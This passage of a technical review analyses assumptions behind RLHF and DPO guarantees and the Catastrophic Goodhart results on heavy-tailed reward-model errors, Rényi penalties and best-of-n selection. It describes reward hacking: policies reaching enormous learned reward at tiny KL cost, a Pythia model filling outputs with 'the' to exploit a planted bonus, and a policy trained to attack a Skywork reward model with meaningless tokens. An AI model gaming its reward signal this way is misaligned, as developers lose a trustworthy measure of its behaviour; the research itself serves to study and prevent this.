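The measured shared component seems larger than the theorem allows. If $b$ is at most half as long as $c_i$, the cosine similarity between statements about different traits can't exceed

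$$\frac{l_b^2}{1+l_b^2}=\frac{0.25}{1.25}=0.2$$

where $l_b$ is the length of $b$. It is hard to call 0.2 a high similarity.

The check for right angles is indirect, because the theory concerns the direction from statements that contradict a trait to statements that fit it. Statements about two traits can have unrelated embeddings because their subjects differ, even if these directions are parallel. Some Persona traits are closely related, such as a desire for independence from human oversight and a desire to replace it, so their directions may well be similar.

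An extension of the theorem covers clusters that are approximately at right angles, but only if their cosine similarity is at most 0.0026. Two directions chosen at random in 4,096 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.016, six times the limit. Similarities that look nearly zero on a plot can therefore still be well above the limit.

Im and Li offer two further measurements to support the Gaussian assumption. They scaled the embeddings to an average length of 1 and calculated the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of each trait's fitting statements. The total variance averaged 0.227 and the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) averaged 0.058. They conclude that the variance is small enough for a Gaussian to be an adequate description. But both measurements depend only on variances and covariances, so a heavy-tailed or otherwise non-Gaussian distribution could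 produce the same values.

The same numbers do show that the clusters aren't round. A standard measure of how many directions share the variance is

$$\frac{(\operatorname{Tr}\Sigma)^2}{\|\Sigma\|_F^2}=\frac{0.227^2}{0.058^2}\approx15$$

The effective dimension of a round cluster in 4,096 dimensions would be 4,096, or about 450 if estimated from only 500 statements. If the averages describe a typical trait, the widest direction has between 6.5% and 26% of the variance, compared with 0.02% in a round cluster. Its standard deviation is therefore 16 to 32 times that of a round cluster with the same total variance. This could cause many errors if the widest direction overlaps with the one that separates fitting from non-fitting statements, however light the tails are.

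The spread also conflicts with the theorem's condition that $v\le 1/(32\sqrt Q)$, which requires clusters to become tighter as the dataset grows. Collecting more statements doesn't change the embeddings of a fixed model. In the theorem's units, the measured spread allows at most 12 examples per cluster, but the number of dimensions requires at least 820, so no dataset size satisfies both conditions. The appendix version of the theorem relaxes the limit on spread just enough to allow 820, but its bound on the error is then in the hundreds of thousands.

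Language models can also have outlier dimensions, a few entries much larger than the rest. In a rescaled vector with 4,096 entries, one entry of 30 would account for 22% of the squared length. If that entry were nearly the same for every text, it would be part of the shared component and cancel when a reward model compared two responses. If it varied with something like punctuation, it could dominate the dot products in the training equation, so that texts with similar punctuation affected each other's margins most.

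The total variance and Frobenius norm don't show whether outlier entries cause the unevenness, because rotating the directions changes neither. To find out, researchers would need the variance and tails of each entry. For ordinary preference data, they should also measure the difference between the two responses' feature vectors, because that difference determines a linear reward model's prediction. The spread of statements about one trait may not predict those differences well.

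### Bounded features and coverage

The theorem from Zhu and colleagues, introduced earlier, assumes a linear reward and limits the lengths of the feature vectors and the weights to $L$ and $B$. It doesn't require Gaussian features, round clusters or right angles. Rescaling satisfies the limit on features, but both limits affect how useful the bound is. The error rate of $\sqrt{d/n}$ given earlier leaves out a factor of $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the slope of the logistic curve at an extreme score gap determined by $L$ and $B$. The number of comparisons needed for a given error therefore grows as $1/\gamma^2$. If the extreme gap corresponds to a win rate of $p$, then $\gamma=p(1-p)$.

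| Most extreme win rate allowed | $\gamma$ | Comparisons needed, relative to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 8 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 640 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 63,000 |

A bound on the features can therefore be true but so loose that the theorem requires an impractical amount of data. This requirement is for the worst case, so actual training may need far fewer comparisons.

For a guarantee about the trained model, the comparisons must also cover the features of the best responses. This condition is about directions in feature space, unlike the earlier one about the probabilities of individual responses. Zhu and colleagues measure coverage by

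$$\Big\|(\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\big(\mathbb E[\phi(x,y^*)]-v\big)\Big\|$$

where $y^*$ is the best response to prompt $x$, $\lambda$ is a small constant, and $v$ is now a reference vector that the developer chooses. The matrix $\Sigma_{\mathcal D}$ records how the features of compared responses differ. Smaller values mean better coverage.

Subtracting the reference vector $v$ removes features that all responses share. Suppose the only two responses have features $(1,1)$ and $(1,0)$. The first feature never differs, so comparisons can't reveal its weight. With $v=0$, the measure becomes arbitrarily large as $\lambda$ shrinks, even though that weight can't affect which response is better. Setting $v=(1,0)$ solves the problem. The researchers suggest using the most common feature vector as $v$, which would also remove much of a shared component like the one in the Persona embeddings.

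Features with uneven variance can still satisfy these assumptions, but the guarantee is then more useful in some directions than in others. Suppose the feature differences have a total variance of 1. If all 4,096 directions share it equally, the measure is 64 for a target one unit away in any of them. If 15 directions share 99% of the variance, the measure is about 4 in those directions and 640 in the rest. Estimating the reward to the same accuracy in one of the low-variance directions would take about 100 times as many comparisons as in the even case.

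Zhu and colleagues expect the features of meaningful text to be concentrated in a small part of the feature space. Their cautious method, described earlier, lowers the scores of responses outside the part that the data cover well. It is therefore much better suited to uneven embeddings than a theory that assumes round clusters.

### When the reward is not linear

Linear rewards are a harder assumption to justify than bounded features. In *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) bound the reward that RLHF loses when this assumption fails. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best linear approximation is never off by more than $\epsilon$, the bound increases by $2\epsilon$, which more data can't reduce. With $\epsilon=0.05$, the increase is 0.1, or a tenth of the full reward scale.

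For DPO, they replace the extra $2\epsilon$ with an alternative term proportional to $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the best policy in the family being trained and the true optimum. They argue that a developer can shrink this term by lowering $\beta$ as the dataset grows, provided the KL divergence stays bounded.

That condition is hard to meet, because lowering $\beta$ also makes the optimal policy more extreme. Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and 0 and are equally likely under the reference model, but the trained model can favour the better one by at most 9 to 1. At $\beta=0.01$, $\beta$ times the KL divergence of the trained model from the optimal policy is 0.097. As $\beta$ falls further, this approaches 0.1, the reward lost by giving the worse response 10% of the time. DPO avoids the loss of reward caused by a nonlinear reward function only if its own family of models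 includes one close enough to the optimal policy.

Developers could test linearity by checking whether a nonlinear reward model predicts held-out human choices better than a linear one when both use the same fixed features. A linear fit to the original features might also underestimate what full training can do, because training can change the features in ways that make a preference easier for a linear output layer to represent. When Im and Li trained all of Llama-2-7B on Persona, the embeddings of "Yes" and "No" prompts generally moved further apart.

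### Which predictions survive?

The prediction that learning slows as values are added doesn't depend on Gaussian features. It follows from averaging the update over more values, as long as examples of one value do little to help another. Im and Li tested it by fine-tuning whole networks on different numbers of Persona traits. Margins grew more slowly with more traits, and test errors rose:

| Number of traits | Mistral-7B test error | Qwen3-8B test error |
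|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 5.6% | 18.3% |

The theorem's bound is proportional to the number of values, but four points are too few to show whether these errors grow the same way. A straight line fits them well, with an $R^2$ of 0.95 for Mistral and 0.99 for Qwen (1 is a perfect fit), but so does a logarithmic curve, with an $R^2$ of 0.96 for both models. Each row also used a different set of traits, so some sets may have been harder to learn.

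The prediction about the amount of data is more fragile, because it depends on the tails of the noise distribution. In the proof, an error occurs only if at least one of many noise terms exceeds a threshold that grows as $\sqrt Q$. For Gaussian noise, the chance of this falls exponentially in $Q$, so $Q$ needs to grow only as $\log K$. If the noise had heavier, $\alpha$-subexponential tails, the chance would fall exponentially in $Q^{\alpha/2}$, and $Q$ would have to grow as $(\log K)^{2/\alpha}$. When $K$ is very large, squaring it would double the data needed per cluster for $\alpha=2$, quadruple it for $\alpha=1$ and multiply it by 16 for $\alpha=\tfrac12$. With power-law tails, $Q$ would have to grow as a power of $K$.

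The experiments don't distinguish these cases, because they varied the number of traits but kept about the same number of examples per trait. To test the prediction, researchers would need to vary both and find how many examples per trait keep the error at a fixed level.

In one experiment with human comparisons, Im and Li trained Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF with DPO, then trained it again with every preference reversed. The loss fell faster in the second run than when they trained the original model on the reversed preferences. Within 100 steps, the difference in log-probability between preferred and rejected responses had returned nearly to its original level. This fits their prediction that a model whose training has separated two groups of examples can learn the opposite preference quickly. But they didn't measure the model's features for HH-RLHF examples, so the experiment doesn't show that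 greater separation caused the faster reversal.

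## How heavy are the tails of reward scores, and why does it matter?

Training favors responses with high scores, so a reward model's rare, very high scores can matter more than its typical ones. Developers rely on the KL penalty to limit the damage when those scores are wrong. Whether the penalty works depends partly on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

### Unlimited reward at almost no KL divergence

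*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the learned reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is a response's true value and $X$ is the reward model's error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Their main theorem assumes that the learned rewards of the reference model's responses are heavy-tailed and have a finite mean. Then for any target $M$ and any $\epsilon>0$, some policy has an average learned reward above $M$ and a KL divergence from the reference model below $\epsilon$. If true value is light-tailed, its average approaches the reference model's as the divergence approaches zero, so the average learned reward can grow without limit while average true value barely changes. This result doesn't require error and value to be independent.

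The proof picks a high threshold and makes responses above it slightly more common. Suppose that a score exceeds $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, so scores above one million have a probability of $10^{-12}$. A new policy produces them 0.1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Counting each as exactly one million, the average rises by about 1,000. The KL divergence is

$$0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}}+0.999\ln 0.999\approx 0.020$$

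These responses have become a billion times more common, but the policy pays only the logarithm of a billion, about 21, and only on 0.1% of its output. With higher thresholds, the same gain costs even less:

| Threshold | Share of outputs moved above it | KL divergence | Gain, heavy-tailed reward | Largest possible gain, standard normal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 1 in 1,000 | 0.020 | 1,000 | 0.20 |
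| $10^9$ | 1 in a million | 0.000027 | 1,000 | 0.007 |
| $10^{12}$ | 1 in a billion | 0.00000003 | 1,000 | 0.0003 |

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that a KL divergence of $K$ can raise the average of a normal reward with standard deviation $\sigma$ by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The last column uses this limit.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. In the example, about one in a trillion of the reference model's responses would score above one million, so an algorithm that learns from its own samples might never draw one. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that training could instead increase both the reward and the divergence, in which case true value might rise.

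They also tried PPO with a reward error that was easy to find. They trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, on a reward model's score plus an artificial heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". The software adjusted the KL penalty to target a KL divergence of 0.5, but the reward still passed one billion and the responses filled up with "the". This shows that the failure can occur in actual training, although the researchers built in the heavy tail themselves and note that clipping the rewards would prevent the failure.

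### When optimisation still helps

A second theorem shows that weakening the KL penalty helps when error and value are independent and light-tailed, value has no upper limit, and the learned reward has a continuous distribution. Under these conditions, the average true value of the optimal policy grows without limit as the penalty weight $\beta$ approaches zero.

This follows from the solution to the RLHF objective, in which the optimal policy weights each response by $e^{U/\beta}=e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$. If $V$ and $X$ are independent, the second factor doesn't change the distribution of $V$. If $V$ is also normal with variance 1, its average rises by $1/\beta$, however large the errors are.

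As stated, the theorem is slightly too broad, because its definition of light tails includes exponential tails. If $X$ has a Laplace distribution with scale 1, the average of $e^{X/\beta}$ is infinite when $\beta \le 1$, so no optimal policy exists. The conclusion requires errors with tails lighter than any exponential.

Kwa and colleagues assume roughly this in a related theorem about keeping only responses with $U$ above a threshold $t$. The average value of the kept responses grows without limit as $t$ rises if $X$ and $V$ are independent, $P(X>t+1)/P(X>t)$ approaches zero, and $V$ has a finite mean but no upper limit. The average instead returns to that of the reference model if $X$ is subexponential in the heavy-tailed sense and $t^p\,P(V>t)/P(X>t)$ approaches zero for some $p>1$.

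In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove similar results for best-of-$n$ selection, which samples $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest score. They assume that true values are bounded and that score errors are independent of them. Suppose half of all responses are correct, with value 1, and the rest have value 0. As $n$ grows, the chance that the selected response is correct approaches 100% for normal errors, 73% for Laplace errors with scale 1, and 50% for heavy-tailed errors, the same as choosing at random.

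The heavy-tailed limit may be irrelevant in practice. In simulations with errors drawn from a Student's $t$-distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, true value began to fall by 512 samples. With 30 degrees of freedom, the distribution is still technically heavy-tailed, but true value was still rising at 512 samples.

### Measured tails

Kwa and colleagues found no clear evidence of heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. More recent work has examined newer reward models. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) studied scores on competition mathematics problems, and Aouad and colleagues plotted the scores of a 70-billion-parameter reward model on four varied prompts.

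| What the reward model scored | Reward model | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | Pythia 1.4B | 30,000 | Roughly normal |
| Random tokens | Starling 7B-alpha | 30,000 | Heavier than normal, otherwise ambiguous |
| Responses from Llama 2 7B-chat | Starling 7B-alpha | 16,000 | Roughly normal, longer tail on the low side |
| Completions by Llama 3.2 1B | Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 5,000 for each of two partial solutions | Top 20% close to normal |
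| Responses from Qwen3 4B | Llama-3.3-Nemotron 70B | 8,192 for each of four prompts | Not normal, longer tail on the low side |

*BEACON* (2025) also found that scores from a Nemotron reward model were roughly normally distributed, with deviations caused mainly by uninformative low scores. A long tail of low scores does not cause the problem described in the theorem, because training moves away from low scores.

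The theorem's condition concerns the reference model's own responses, and nobody would start from a policy that produces random text, so the last three rows are more relevant than the random tokens. The ambiguous Starling result is also hard to interpret because one of the tests, the Hill estimator, depends on where zero is, and reward scores have no natural zero. The estimator divides each top score by a cut-off and averages the logarithms of these ratios. With a cut-off of 2, a score of 3 contributes $\ln(3/2)=0.41$. If every score and the cut-off were 10 points higher, the same response would contribute $\ln(13/12)=0.08$.

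Optimised inputs show how high scores can go, but not how often high scores occur. Kwa and colleagues used a gradient-guided search to find token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's responses, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 and gain only 0.019 points on average. (The paper gives 0.026, which doesn't match its own inputs.) A policy with the same divergence could instead sample only from the best one in about 630,000 of Llama's usual responses. The search found no way to reach an enormous reward with a small KL divergence, but it covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences.

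The other samples can also miss rare failures. If one response in 100,000 received a huge score, a sample of 16,000 would have an 85% chance of containing none. Yet a policy could produce such responses 1% of the time with a KL divergence of only 0.06. Strictly speaking, no language model's rewards are heavy-tailed, because a limited context length allows only finitely many inputs. The practical question is whether some scores are very large without being correspondingly improbable.

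Later papers don't always describe these findings accurately. In the introduction to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) cite *Catastrophic Goodhart* as evidence that reward-model scores show heavy-tailed behaviour, but its measurements mostly suggested light tails. Later in their paper, they say that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. Gui and colleagues cite *Catastrophic Goodhart* more accurately, as an analysis of what happens if the error is heavy-tailed.

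### Is the error independent of true value?

Light tails are reassuring only in combination with independence, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models probably violate independence. They give an example in which $V$ is standard normal and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when $V$ is between −1 and 1, but is zero otherwise. Both distributions are light-tailed. A learned reward above 10 still almost always comes from a mediocre response with a large error, because true value alone exceeds 10 with a probability of about $10^{-23}$. As the threshold rises, the average true value approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. (They give the limit as 0, but normal errors still favour the best of the mediocre responses.)

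Measurements on tasks with checkable answers suggest that this kind of dependence is common. In *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) used six recent reward models to score responses to mathematics and coding problems, with 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct responses had higher scores on average, but the scores of incorrect responses often varied more.

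Suppose both sets of scores are normal. Correct responses score $m$ points higher on average, but the standard deviation of incorrect scores is larger by $s$. The highest incorrect score then catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

$$n^*=e^{m^2/(2s^2)}$$

Beyond this point, sampling more responses tends to make the selected answer worse. The number is extremely sensitive to the difference in spread. The table assumes that correct responses score one point higher on average and that their scores have a standard deviation of 1.

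| Standard deviation of incorrect scores | Approximate $n^*$ |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 |
| 1.25 | 3,000 |
| 1.1 | $5\times10^{21}$ |

Accuracy eventually falls to zero in all three cases, although in the third this would never happen in practice. A test for heavy tails would detect none of them, because a mixture of two normal distributions is light-tailed. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) makes the same point about normal mixtures, in which the component with the larger variance typically determines the highest rewards.

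Gui and colleagues found few such failures on real sets of responses, and all of them were in code generation. This is compatible with the finding about variance, because their main public dataset has only 32 responses per prompt, too few to show a decline that begins after 3,000 samples.

Both studies could measure errors because the answers were objectively right or wrong. Most preference data has no independent record of true value. Researchers can use a stronger reward model instead, but that only measures how much the two models disagree. Claims about whether error depends on true value in ordinary conversations therefore remain largely assumptions, and collecting more reward scores doesn't change that.

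### A penalty for large probability ratios

Zhang, Li and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with Rényi divergence, which for an order $\alpha>1$ is

$$D_\alpha(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})=\frac{1}{\alpha-1}\ln\sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^\alpha}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\alpha-1}}$$

The Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$ approaches the KL divergence as $\alpha$ approaches 1. Higher orders penalize making a rare response common much more heavily. In the $1/x^2$ example, moving 0.1% of outputs above a reward of one million produces a KL divergence of 0.020 but an order-2 Rényi divergence of 13.8. If the order-2 divergence were limited to 0.020, the policy could move only one output in seven million above that threshold, which would raise its average reward by about 0.14 points instead of 1,000.

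The choice of constraint also changes the optimal policy. Under a KL constraint, a response's weight grows exponentially with its reward. Under a binding Rényi constraint of order $\alpha$, the weight is proportional to $(r-t)^{1/(\alpha-1)}$ above some threshold $t$ and zero below it. With $\alpha=2$, a response 10 points above the threshold gets 10 times the weight of a response 1 point above it, compared with about 8,100 times under exponential weighting with $\beta=1$.

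Their guarantee assumes that rewards are sub-Weibull. This is the family that the previous section called $\alpha$-subexponential, with the tail parameter now written $\theta$, so values below 1 allow heavy tails. For any policy,

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\le C\Big(2^{1/\theta}\big[D_\alpha(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})+c\big]^{1/\theta}+2\Big)$$

where $C$ is the scale constant from that definition, applied to the rewards minus their mean, and $c$ depends on $\alpha$ and $\theta$. The right-hand side is finite, so a fixed Rényi limit rules out unlimited reward.

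The bound is loose for small changes. For a standard normal reward, $C$ is 1.63 and $c$ can be 1, so the bound allows a gain of 5.6 even when the policy hasn't changed and the true gain is zero. It also doesn't apply to power-law tails, including the $1/x^2$ example. A Rényi penalty can still limit reward for these tails if its order $\alpha$ is high enough, because a finite limit requires the reward to have a finite moment of order $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$. For a $1/x^2$ tail, any order above 2 is enough, but order 2 is not.

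More importantly, the theorem bounds the learned reward but doesn't guarantee any gain in true value. A penalty could prevent enormous scores and still favour responses with moderate errors.

### Tests with artificial heavy tails

To test the Rényi penalty, Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against a small reward model fitted to HH-RLHF. They made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising their absolute value to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping the sign. With a power of 8, a score of 3 becomes 6,561. They used a larger reward model, which played no part in training, as a proxy for true value.

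As training continued, the larger model's scores rose and then fell under the KL penalty, whereas they typically rose and levelled off under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10. But every run used the same penalty weight, and Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than KL divergence, so some of the benefit may have come from a stronger penalty. Tuning the weight separately for each divergence would help to separate the effect of penalty strength from that of the divergence itself.

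A second experiment trained a model to attack a Skywork reward model with meaningless token sequences. Under the KL penalty, the target score again kept rising after another reward model's score had begun to fall. The Rényi penalties reduced this gap. The rewards under KL also had a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, but that tail is weak evidence about the reference model's ordinary responses because it came from a model trained to exploit the scorer.

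### Limits for best-of-n selection

Best-of-$n$ selection can't make any response more than $n$ times as likely as it is under the reference model, so its Rényi divergence from that model is at most $\ln n$. In the $1/x^2$ example, the best of 64 responses has an average score of about 14, compared with 2 for a single response, at a KL divergence of about 3.2. A policy free to choose any distribution could raise the average score by 1,000 at a KL divergence of 0.02.

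For sub-Weibull rewards, Zhang, Li and colleagues prove that the gain in learned reward grows at most in proportion to $(\ln n)^{1/\theta}$ when the number of samples $n$ is large. Going from 64 to 4,096 samples doubles $\ln n$, which multiplies this term by about 1.4 for $\theta=2$, by 2 for $\theta=1$ and by 4 for $\theta=\tfrac12$.

This bound also covers only the learned reward. Gui and colleagues show that the true value of the selected response depends on how the scores rank the responses, not on how large the scores are. Raising every score to the eighth power while keeping its sign would make the tail much heavier but leave every selection unchanged. Measuring the tail of the scores therefore can't establish whether best-of-$n$ is safe. Researchers have to measure the true value of the highest-ranked responses by checking the answers or asking people to judge them.
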